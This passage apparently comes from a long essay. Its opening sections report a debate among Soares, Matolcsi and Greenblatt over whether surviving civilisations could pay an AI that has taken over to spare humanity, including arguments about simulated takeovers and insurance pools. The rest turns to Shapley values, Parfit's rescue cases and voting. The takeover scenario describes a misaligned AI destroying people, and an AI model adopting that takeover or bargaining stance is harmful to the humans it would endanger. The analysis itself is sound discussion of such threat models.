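The weight of the surviving branches depends on when they separated from the doomed ones. Soares starts with people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching, whom almost no quantum accident could save. If Earth is in fact doomed, he guesses that saving it from the present onward would take more than 75 such accidents, though he says he hasn't thought about this in detail. He thinks 75 would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years earlier, because quantum events affect who is born. He puts the points of no return weeks, months or perhaps years before the end, but not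 decades.

Matolcsi thinks that even five years leave much more room for chance. For instance, a war could stop computer chip production and give researchers more time. He also points out that most people would still see a version of themselves that branched off a few years ago as themselves, so these survivors would have a personal motive to help.

Going further back produces more survivors but weakens that motive, and gives each survivor more doomed populations to care about. A large number of doomed populations doesn't by itself make the help worthless. If one branch in a billion survives, and each survivor gives a millionth of its resources to a random fallen civilisation, every fallen civilisation gets about 10^−15 of a universe, which is still tens of millions of stars if a universe has 2^75.

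Soares therefore relied on another difficulty, that the survivors wouldn't know whom to save. They could imagine vast numbers of plausible civilisations that have almost no branch weight. He compared this to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. It is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of its particles now, but extremely hard to describe one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. If only one branch in a billion survives, the amount the survivors can offer is halved about 30 times. Spreading their payments over 2^50 times too many candidates halves it another 50 times, and after 80 halvings they can no longer buy a star.

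Matolcsi replied that the AI has the same difficulty, because it doesn't know which histories are real either. Suppose that life solves alignment in half of all branches and runs two simulations each time it does. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that can't tell whether its takeover is real or simulated should think there is a two-thirds probability that it is simulated, even if the simulators have imagined a planet quite unlike its own.

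The two argued about this at length until Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet on which of them a panel of judges would support. The bet never took place because Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms. He conceded that his argument about identifying the right civilisations was wrong. The simulators could, for example, wait for a real alien species nearby to reach the point of launching a dangerous AI and use that as their sample. He also conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of such an agreement was "not vanishingly small", though he had implied that it was. Earlier, he had withdrawn an objection based on a misreading, after Greenblatt pointed out that the AI could keep everything except one planet's worth of resources.

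Soares didn't concede that people should expect a good outcome. He thought the scheme amounted to aliens buying the people an AI would otherwise destroy, or recordings of their minds, possibly for strange purposes. He also didn't withdraw his claim that branches with the same people tend to fail together. Another participant still doubted the argument that had persuaded Soares, who agreed that fooling a superintelligence would be hard in practice but thought this no longer mattered.

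### The insurance pool

Greenblatt wanted to widen the group of payers to include aliens. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will survive their own AI would all follow the policy of paying for those that don't. Soares summarised the sum as follows. Each survivor spends a millionth of its resources, and one civilisation in a thousand survives. The AI's price for distance, fees and rival offers takes away another factor of 1,000. Each doomed civilisation then gets

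1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

of a universe. With 2^75 stars in a universe, one trillionth is nearly 40 billion stars, but it is only 1/200 of what a year's delay costs on Ord's figure. The billionth that remains before the last deduction would cover that cost five times over.

Greenblatt considered it cautious to assume that one civilisation in a thousand survives. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent, and expected 30 per cent of comparable civilisations to avoid one even in the worst tenth of cases. He understood Soares to put the chance of a takeover at about 85 per cent, but thought that even then it was very unlikely that more than 99.9 per cent of such civilisations would fail.

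Whether civilisations can insure one another against failure depends on why they fail. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have a 15 per cent chance of survival. If their chances are independent, about 150 will survive and can help the rest. But if one fact about computer science decides the result for all of them, there is a 15 per cent chance that they all survive and an 85 per cent chance that they all fail. Either way, the insurance helps nobody, even though each civilisation's chance of survival is still 15 per cent.

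Shared causes of failure can leave very little in the pool for each failed civilisation, even if a few civilisations survive. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, one civilisation in a billion solves it, and if not, almost all do. A civilisation that fails can be practically certain that alignment is hard in its reality. There are then a billion failed civilisations for each survivor, so if the survivor gives up one millionth of a universe, each of them receives only 10^−15 of a universe before any deductions. That is a million times less than if one in a thousand had survived.

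Adding aliens to the pool helps with causes of failure that vary from planet to planet, such as reckless politics. It doesn't help if the mathematics of alignment is too hard for everyone, since mathematics is the same everywhere. Soares was most worried about an intermediate case, in which a far more competent civilisation could solve the problem but humans and aliens like them couldn't come close. Pooling with those aliens would then be little better than pooling with every branch of humanity from the past 12,000 years.

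The competent civilisations could pay, but they have less reason to join. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large tumour in his throat who asks healthy people to share an insurance policy. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten, just as a civilisation could adopt the policy of paying before it works out how likely it is to survive. He compared this to a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi, where an updateless agent pays even though it could calculate the digit.

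Soares accepted that an agent might reasonably ignore a distant digit of pi when making a decision. He thought a civilisation's competence was different, because the civilisation uses that competence to judge the deal. If it ignored how well it can think, it might overlook better ways to insure itself. One participant answered that the party to the deal would be the AI a successful civilisation builds, and that this AI's reasoning needn't depend on how competent its makers were.

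The same participant thought that 2^−75 might not matter at all to an updateless AI. Such an AI would judge the offer by what it believed before learning how hard alignment was, when the survivors had a reasonable chance of existing. It might spare people in return for a payment from a world where alignment is easy. But if alignment is hard as a matter of mathematics, no branch contains that world, so nobody makes the payment. As with the deterministic coin in Nesov's game, the policy's benefits would not appear in any count of successes across a real multiverse.

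### Why work on a fixed outcome?

Matolcsi also objected that this reasoning would apply to Soares's own work on AI safety. If quantum chance over the past 50 years could change humanity's prospects by no more than 2^−75, then Soares's life could not change them by more than that either, because chance had determined whether he was born. Matolcsi concluded that Soares would, in that case, do more good by buying mosquito nets than by working on AI safety.

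A year of work raises the same problem. Illness, accidents and scandals vary between branches, so Matolcsi supposed that in the coming year a fairly lucky branch would get the equivalent of 0.01 more years of Soares's work than a typical branch. If that extra work changed the probability of success by less than 2^−72, a full year of his work would change it by less than 2^−62.

Greenblatt illustrated the objection with an estimate. He supposed that Soares was 35, and that without him the risk of a takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. One quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether Soares was born, and so could change the risk by nearly four trillion times 2^−75. Presumably 75 events could change it by more. Greenblatt also suggested that over only 10 years, about 10 quantum events might spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. If his career lasted 20 years,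 that week would reduce the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion.

Greenblatt admitted his argument was messy, because it averages over settled facts. The estimate of 1 in 10 billion might mean that Soares's work reduces the risk by that much in every possible case. Or there might be one chance in a million that the facts allow his work to reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, with no effect otherwise. Both give the same average, but if the facts have already doomed everybody, changing who was born wouldn't produce survivors who could trade to save the rest. The estimate is a good reason to think the work is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much weight the survivors have once a population has failed.

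Soares replied that determinism alone was no reason to give up, a point Yudkowsky had already made. He agreed that a person's reason to act comes from the worlds whose chances of survival depend on what she does. She may think most of the possibilities are fixed and still work for the sake of the others. Suppose she gives a 45 per cent probability to success whatever anyone does, 45 per cent to failure whatever anyone does, and 10 per cent to a case in which her work raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Her work then adds 0.1 percentage points to the overall chance of success.

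Matolcsi saw a tension in Soares's position. If Soares justified his work by its correlation with the work of similar people in more sensitive worlds, the same correlation should also support an insurance agreement with them. Yet Soares had compared doomed people who claim a part in their own rescue to a child claiming credit for a fireman's rescue. However, correlated work helps as long as similar people in sensitive worlds work too, while insurance also requires enough of them to survive, with enough resources to cover everyone who didn't.

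### What the agents contribute

If Soares is right that nearly all branches starting from the same people end in the same way, their successes aren't separate strokes of luck. This supports part of the claim that success follows from what an agent is. But an outcome can be the same in every branch without being the agent's doing. If the woman's digit of pi is even, she wins her bet in every branch, though she had no part in making it even.

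Values explain little of why some branches survive, since people in the doomed branches want to live as much as the survivors do. Soares attributes the difference mainly to competence and to how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, moderate or hard. Careful builders solve it in nearly every branch unless it is hard, while careless builders solve it only if it is easy, so careful builders have about a two-thirds chance of success and careless ones about one third. How carefully they work determines the result in almost every branch if the problem is moderate, but makes almost no difference if it is easy or hard.

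How much of an agent's success is luck also depends on how one describes the agent. The description "humanity 50 years ago" leaves open who was born afterwards, so it covers branches with very different prospects. "The people alive when the AI starts" leaves much less to chance, and their success depends more on what they are like. But by then they have had decades of good or bad luck in who was born, who fell ill and what people discovered. Agents who share only their values and decision procedure can differ in all of these ways.

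## Who deserves credit when many correlated agents succeed?

Suppose two sisters in different towns make decisions in the same way, and each gives blood. A surgeon uses one sister's blood to save a patient, while the other's expires unused. A question about "credit" could be about three different things. The first is whether each sister chose well, and the answer is the same for both because they had the same information and the same reasons. The second is what difference each made, which was a life in one case and nothing in the other. The third is how much praise each deserves, and people disagree about that because some praise choices and others praise results.

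The conclusion of the multiverse argument is that success belongs first to a shared policy and then to any individual. This is a claim about what made the difference and who deserves praise, while decision theories are about what to choose. An agent can therefore use a decision theory to decide to cooperate with its copies without settling how to divide the credit for what they achieve.

### What difference one agent makes

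An agent's counterfactual impact is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened had that agent not acted. This measure is sensible for an agent working alone but gives odd results when agents work together.

Suppose two donors give to a project worth 100 units. If the project needs both donations, it would have failed if one donor had not given, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 and their impacts add up to 200. If either donation would have been enough on its own, the project would have succeeded without the other, so each donor has an impact of zero. The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives a historical example of the second case in *Shapley values*. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and each would have done so without the other, so neither had any counterfactual impact.

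People who pursue their own counterfactual impact can also end up with a worse joint result. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, while two smaller projects cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. Alice and Bob can each claim an impact of 15 if they fund the large project together, but only 10 if they each fund a small one, even though the small projects produce 20 units in total.

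One defence of counterfactual impact is that people's individual figures shouldn't be added together. Alice's figure compares the actual world with one where only she didn't give, and Bob's compares it with one where only he didn't. Their joint impact is the difference between the actual world and one where neither gave, which for the large project is 15. On this defence, Bob could also gain a further 5 units of impact by persuading Alice to switch to the small projects with him. All of this is correct, but it doesn't tell us how much of the 15 is due to Alice.

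### Dividing a joint result

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for doing so. Imagine that the agents join a project one at a time, and that each gets credit for whatever its arrival adds. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which they could arrive. For *n* agents, agent *i* gets

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*B* with *i*) − *v*(*B*)], summed over all *n*! orders

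*B* is the group that arrives before *i* in a given order, and *v* is the value a group would produce on its own.

If the project needs both donors, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100. Each donor comes second in half the orders, so each gets 50. If one donation is enough, the first to arrive adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 50. Alice and Bob would get 7.5 each for the large project and 10 each for the small ones, so pursuing their Shapley values would lead them to the better result.

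Sempere argues for the Shapley value mainly because it is the only rule with four attractive properties:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two agents who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- If two independent projects count as one, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two.
- An agent who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.

He also argues that the Shapley value gives a better idea of what things cost. Suppose saving a life takes a charity to do the work, an evaluator to research the charity, a writer to publicise it and a donor to pay for it, and each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully say that the life would have been lost without their $5,000, but saving another life the same way would cost $20,000. The Shapley value credits each with a quarter of a life, which implies the correct price of $20,000 per life.

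Shapley values take account of what people would otherwise have done. In one of Sempere's cases, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would have spent on something half as useful. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the two foundations' counterfactual impacts are $1.2 million and $400,000, which add up to more than the $1.4 million they spent. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000.

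The Shapley value also divides responsibility for harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of the language model GPT-2. The first copy to appear does all the damage, which is 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, but each person's Shapley value is −1 million.

### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Parfit describes several cases that make it hard to assign people shares of a result. Sempere (2020) tests the Shapley value on these cases in *Shapley Values II*.

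In the First Rescue Mission, rising water threatens a hundred trapped miners. Four people can save them by standing on a platform, where their combined weight raises a lift. A woman can join three others on the platform, or go elsewhere and save ten people by herself. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place. In the Second Rescue Mission, nobody can replace her, but she could save fifty people elsewhere.

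Dividing each rescue equally among the people who carry it out gives her bad advice in both cases:

| Case | Her choice | Equal share | Shapley value | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mission | Join | 25 | 26 | 100 |
| First mission | Go elsewhere | 10 | 28 | 110 |
| Second mission | Join | 25 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Second mission | Go elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the First Rescue Mission, her Shapley value for going elsewhere is 28 because she would add 100 lives if she arrived fourth and 10 if she arrived in any other position. Crediting her with 28 lives is strange, since she saves ten people and the others save the miners. The extra 18 credits her for having been available. The Shapley value favors the right choice in both missions, but she doesn't need it because she can compare the totals in the last column.

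In the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform when four would have been enough, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere gives each a fifth of the credit if they all saw the danger at once. If the fifth person came only because she saw the other four there, he gives her nothing and the others a quarter each. The difference is that in the second case she wouldn't have come if one of the four had been missing, so she couldn't have taken that person's place.

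Parfit also imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman makes a counterfactual difference, and the Shapley value assigns each of them half a death. Sempere finds this counterintuitive but isn't sure it is wrong. If two people simultaneously revived a dead man, and either could have done it alone, Sempere would be content to give each half the credit.

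Parfit's own principle is that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. By this principle, both gunmen acted wrongly, and we don't have to divide responsibility for the death between them. The logical view also applies to sets of acts, but only those that depend on the same computation. Parfit's principle applies even if the gunmen think in completely different ways.

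### Who counts as an agent?

Sempere lists other properties that a fair rule should have. The Shapley value has none of them, and it is the only rule with the first four properties, so no rule can have all the properties. He calls this an impossibility theorem and says it probably isn't original.

One missing property is that agents shouldn't be able to change their total share of the credit by merging or splitting up. Suppose an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity persuades another 500,000 to come by sending reminders. If the government counts as a single agent, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the same people do the same work but the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000.

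Another is that shares should reflect effort. Peter hears of a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and tells Anna, who supplies both. Pamela hears of a similar project and tells Anna, and the two of them split the cost and the work. If each project needed both people to happen, Peter gets half the credit for the first and Pamela gets half the credit for the second.

A rule should also specify who or what receives a share of the credit. In a puzzle Sempere includes, Emma hears a rock splash into a pond, looks round and saves 30 drowning puppies. She wouldn't have noticed them without the rock. If the rock counts as a participant, it gets credit for 15 puppies. Most people would leave out the rock, but Emma's parents were necessary too, and so were theirs. If the calculation includes everyone whose actions led to the rescue, Emma's share becomes tiny.

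### The two buttons

Ord raised a different objection to using Shapley values, which is that they can give bad advice once somebody else has already acted. A case with two buttons shows how. Alice and Bob can each press one button once. Every press of the green button saves 2 chickens from a factory farm. The red button saves 3, but only if both of them press it. The number of chickens saved is

| | Bob presses red | Bob presses green |
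|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses red** | 3 | 2 |
| **Alice presses green** | 2 | 4 |

Suppose Alice goes first and is almost certain that Bob will press red. She expects to make a difference of nearly 3 chickens by pressing red and 2 by pressing green, so she presses red. Bob sees this and calculates that he would make a difference of 3 by pressing red and 2 by pressing green, so he presses red too. Each claims credit for saving 3 chickens, 6 in total, but together they have saved only 3. If both had pressed green, each would have claimed credit for 2, and they would have saved 4.

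Alice and Bob each have a Shapley value of 1.5 if both press red and 2 if both press green, which correctly favours green. But once Alice has pressed red, Bob's Shapley value is 1.5 if he presses red and 2 if he presses green, because if he presses green, Alice's press achieves nothing and he gets all the credit. If he tries to maximise his Shapley value, he will press green and save 2 chickens when he could have saved 3.

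Ord suggests treating decisions already made as part of the environment and dividing credit only among people who have yet to decide. Bob would then get credit for 3 chickens if he pressed red and 2 if he pressed green, so he would press red.

Now suppose Alice and Bob are exact copies who choose in separate rooms with the same information. They can't press different buttons, so they save 3 chickens if they press red or 4 if they press green. An agent who thinks its choice settles or indicates its copy's choice presses green without calculating anybody's share. A causal agent might press red. If it gives a probability *q* to the other pressing red, it expects to save 2 + *q* chickens by pressing red and 4 − 2*q* by pressing green, so it presses red if *q* is above two thirds.

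### When the agents are copies

Sempere's definitions show why it is difficult to divide credit among exact copies, though he doesn't work out that case himself. Suppose that 1,000 copies with the same information each decide whether to contribute to a project worth 100 units, which succeeds only if they all contribute. Calculating their Shapley values requires knowing what each of the 2^1000 possible groups of copies would produce without the rest. On the logical view, only two of those groups can occur, because either all the copies contribute or none do. A case in which 999 contribute and one refuses would require the same computation to give two different outputs.

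The policy of contributing therefore makes a difference of 100. On the logical view, each copy's choice also makes a difference of 100, because if any copy had refused, all of them would have. Adding the copies' figures gives 100,000, but this counts the same difference a thousand times.

Any division that adds up to 100 fits the two possible cases, including one that gives everything to the copy in the northernmost room. An equal division, which gives each copy 0.1, seems natural because nothing distinguishes the copies. The Shapley value's rule about equal agents would pick this division, but it identifies equal agents by what they would add to groups that can't occur. The equal split is therefore a convention that might be useful for sharing out a prize, but it doesn't measure anything that one copy did apart from the others.

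Causal theorists avoid this problem because they can imagine stopping one copy's hand while the other 999 contribute, and so can assign a value to every group. If lightning jams a real copy's button, everyone else can also observe what the project loses. But this measures what a button press contributes rather than what a choice contributes, because the copy with the jammed button made the same choice as the rest.

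The choice of convention matters when someone other than the copies contributes. Suppose the project needs 999 copies and one stranger who decides in her own way. If the copies' shared procedure counts as one agent, the stranger gets 50 of the 100 units of credit. If each copy counts separately, she gets 0.1. She could reasonably object to losing almost all her credit when the copies all follow the same decision procedure.

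Credit is easier to divide causally among agents in different worlds, because they rarely work on one joint project. In the example of 1,000 worlds where effort sometimes caused success, each of the 100 extra successes happened in a single world, so a causal theorist can credit it to the agents in that world. On the logical view, the shared policy made the difference in all 100.

The more speculative of Sempere's two suggestions for deciding whom to include is to count each moment of consciousness as a separate agent. A person's share of the credit would then grow with the necessary effort she put in, and merging people into an organisation would no longer change their shares. This doesn't help with copies, since their corresponding moments of choice also occur together or not at all.

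Sempere also suggests letting the answer depend on one's decision theory. He thinks Ord's objection is really a dispute about decision theory. If donors treat everyone else's commitments as fixed, someone who loves a mediocre charity can manipulate them into supporting it by committing to it early. Sempere proposes that causal agents include only people they can causally affect, and that agents who follow TDT, UDT or FDT also include some people who have already decided. A participant in the discussion of his earlier essay similarly proposes combining Shapley values with FDT by asking whose decisions are linked to one's own, but suspects that very few people's are.

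These proposals change which agents are counted but still count each one separately. For perfectly correlated agents, the logical view also requires replacing all the copies with the one procedure they share. The Shapley value can then divide credit between that procedure and other, independent agents, but any division among the copies themselves remains a convention.

### Voting

Elections involve millions of people, many of whom think alike. Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth $10 billion to society, and she wins by a single vote with 10 million votes. If any one of her voters had stayed home, the race would have tied and her opponent would have taken office, so each of them has a counterfactual impact of $10 billion. These impacts add up to $100 quadrillion. Dividing the $10 billion equally instead gives each voter credit for $1,000.

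Before the election, nobody knows whether a single vote will decide it. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, voting for the candidate has an expected value of $1,000. At 1 in a million, it is worth $10,000. A voter who multiplies the chance of being decisive by her equal share of the result, $1,000, discounts her vote twice, once because other people's votes were also necessary and again because hers might not be. At 1 in a million, she gets a tenth of a cent and stays at home. The Shapley value doesn't need the second discount, since it gives a candidate's supporters shares of the result even when the candidate wins easily.

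An equal share of the credit is the wrong basis for deciding whether to vote, for the same reason it was in the rescue missions. Suppose a billion people have contributed to a project worth $1 billion, and it needs one more contribution of $2 to succeed. Someone who expected a billionth of the credit would compare $1 with $2 and let the project fail.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* compares causal and evidential reasons to vote. It imagines an election between Daisy, who would be a much better president, and Donald. A voter in New Jersey would have to miss a couple of hours of work to vote. Forecasters expect Daisy to win between 56 and 64 per cent of the vote there and give her well over a 99 per cent chance of carrying the state. The voter's ballot will almost certainly not change the result, so CDT seems to advise her to stay at work. The paper cites an estimate by Aaron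 Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan that one vote in a less certain state has about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the presidency, which might be enough for CDT to justify voting there.

EDT can also give the voter in New Jersey a reason to vote. Her voting is evidence that similar people elsewhere will vote too, including in the states that decide the result. The link doesn't have to be strong. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Newcomb's problem, the paper finds the same low threshold of 50.05 per cent.

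Suppose a million like-minded people in the deciding states are unsure whether to vote, and her voting makes each of them 0.1 percentage points more likely to do so. She should then expect about 1,000 more votes for Daisy. If each vote adds one ten-millionth to Daisy's chance of winning, together they add 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1 million if the stakes are $10 billion.

However, whatever motivates Daisy's supporters may also motivate Donald's. If the voter should also expect 900 more votes for Donald, Daisy gains only 100 votes on balance, worth $100,000. An altruist would also have to subtract the cost to all 1,900 extra voters, which at $50 each comes to $95,000. The paper calls exact cancellation unlikely, which is fair, but in this example partial cancellation is enough to remove nearly all of the altruist's gain.

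The paper argues that one person's vote can still be evidence about the result when there are polls, because polls leave the result uncertain in the states that matter and can reveal correlations as well as hide them, for example by showing that other voters share that person's concerns. It also accepts an odd consequence of EDT, that someone who has always happened to vote for the loser might have to vote for Donald to get evidence that Daisy will win. Few people could be in that position, because most people can't choose the opposite of what most others choose. If one person in a group of ten always chooses differently from the other nine, each of those nine agrees with eight others.

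The paper's evidence for correlation comes largely from demographic groups. People with similar backgrounds may vote alike because they have heard the same news or grown up in the same kind of town. That correlation might be enough for EDT, unless the voter already knows from her own motives what she would learn from her vote. On the logical view, she can count only the people who would decide differently if her way of deciding returned a different answer, and there could be far fewer of them.

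### The voter's illusion

People seem to respond to what their choices indicate. In the first of two experiments in Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told the opposite. As the researchers had predicted, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told indicated a long life.

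The other experiment gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides elections. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes by political science students, the participants imagined supporting one of two parties with 4 million supporters each, in an electorate that also had 4 million independents. Under one theory, both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout would win.

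One vote has the same causal effect under either theory, but only the second makes a participant's decision to vote evidence that her party will win. More participants said they would vote when they read the second theory. According to Wikisum's notes, these participants were also more likely to think that their voting would affect other supporters. The notes come with a warning that they may be inaccurate, and they include the criticism that people may not behave in real elections as they say they would on a questionnaire.

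Quattrone and Tversky call the effect a "voter's illusion". It is certainly an illusion if a voter thinks that her ballot causes other people to cast theirs. But an evidential agent could vote because her choice is evidence about theirs, without believing that it causes them. The cold-water experiment resembles the smoking lesion, because a student can't improve his heart by keeping his arm in the water, and his choice affects nothing else that matters to him. On the logical view, keeping it there is therefore a mistake. Voting may not be a mistake if enough of the other supporters use the same reasoning to decide whether to vote.

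A voter can have a good evidential reason to vote without deserving credit for the result. If Daisy wins the presidency by a wide margin, the woman in New Jersey may have chosen well but made no causal difference. She might still deserve some praise for giving up two hours of work.

### Praise and the fireman

Another of Parfit's cases shows how far the praise someone deserves can diverge from the difference they make. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Sempere notes that Y's Shapley value could be positive even if Y had meant to kill him anyway. If a painless death counts as −1 and the painful one as −1,001, X gets −500.5 and Y gets +499.5. Y murdered the man, and Y's value is positive only because this spared him pain that Y may not have known about.

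Sempere accepts that Shapley values are a poor guide to rewards and punishments. He suggests that people who want to set an example should sometimes judge others by the expected value of their actions instead of by the results. If they calculate that value from the information the person had, they can praise a kind act that went wrong and condemn a villain too incompetent to do any harm. If they calculate it from their own information, they can praise a capable entrepreneur who was unlucky.

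On this approach, the sisters who gave blood deserve equal praise because their donations had the same expected value. Correlated agents in lucky and unlucky worlds also deserve equal praise, as long as they had the same information. This fits the idea that some credit belongs to a shared policy. But it doesn't follow that the sister whose blood expired gets any credit for the patient who lived.

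Soares and Matolcsi disagreed about a similar claim when they debated insurance between civilisations. Matolcsi argued that people's decision to pay for others if they themselves survive is evidence that successful civilisations elsewhere are willing to pay too. In that sense, he thought, their own decision partly saves them if they fail.

Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman out of a burning building and says that she would do the same if she were that big and strong. Soares allowed that, in a sense, the child's decision contributes to the rescue, but he thought that "vanishingly little" of the credit goes to her. He later explained that he had meant the comparison partly as a reductio ad absurdum, and that the analogy would have been closer if the fireman had been saving the child.

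Matolcsi replied that near-copies are different. A child's good intentions are almost no evidence of what a trained fireman will do. But someone in a recently separated branch has nearly the same character, abilities and habits of thought as her counterpart, and may differ from her mainly in luck. If she had decided otherwise, her counterpart probably would have too.

A commenter thought that even "vanishingly little" credit was too much. He argued that on the common-sense view, whoever makes a decision deserves the credit for it, unless the credit belongs to the algorithm behind it. Other agents deserve none, even if they run the same algorithm.

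On this view, a shared procedure can deserve credit without that credit passing to everyone who follows it. Suppose two firemen in separate worlds are near-copies, equally willing to enter a burning building. One saves a woman, and the other never gets a call. The second fireman may deserve as much praise for his courage, and on the logical view both men's decisions may depend on the same computation. But if he claims a share of the credit for the rescue, he should also accept a share of the blame when another near-copy makes the same decision, misjudges a weak floor and gets a colleague killed. Few people would blame him for that death, since he wasn't at the fire.
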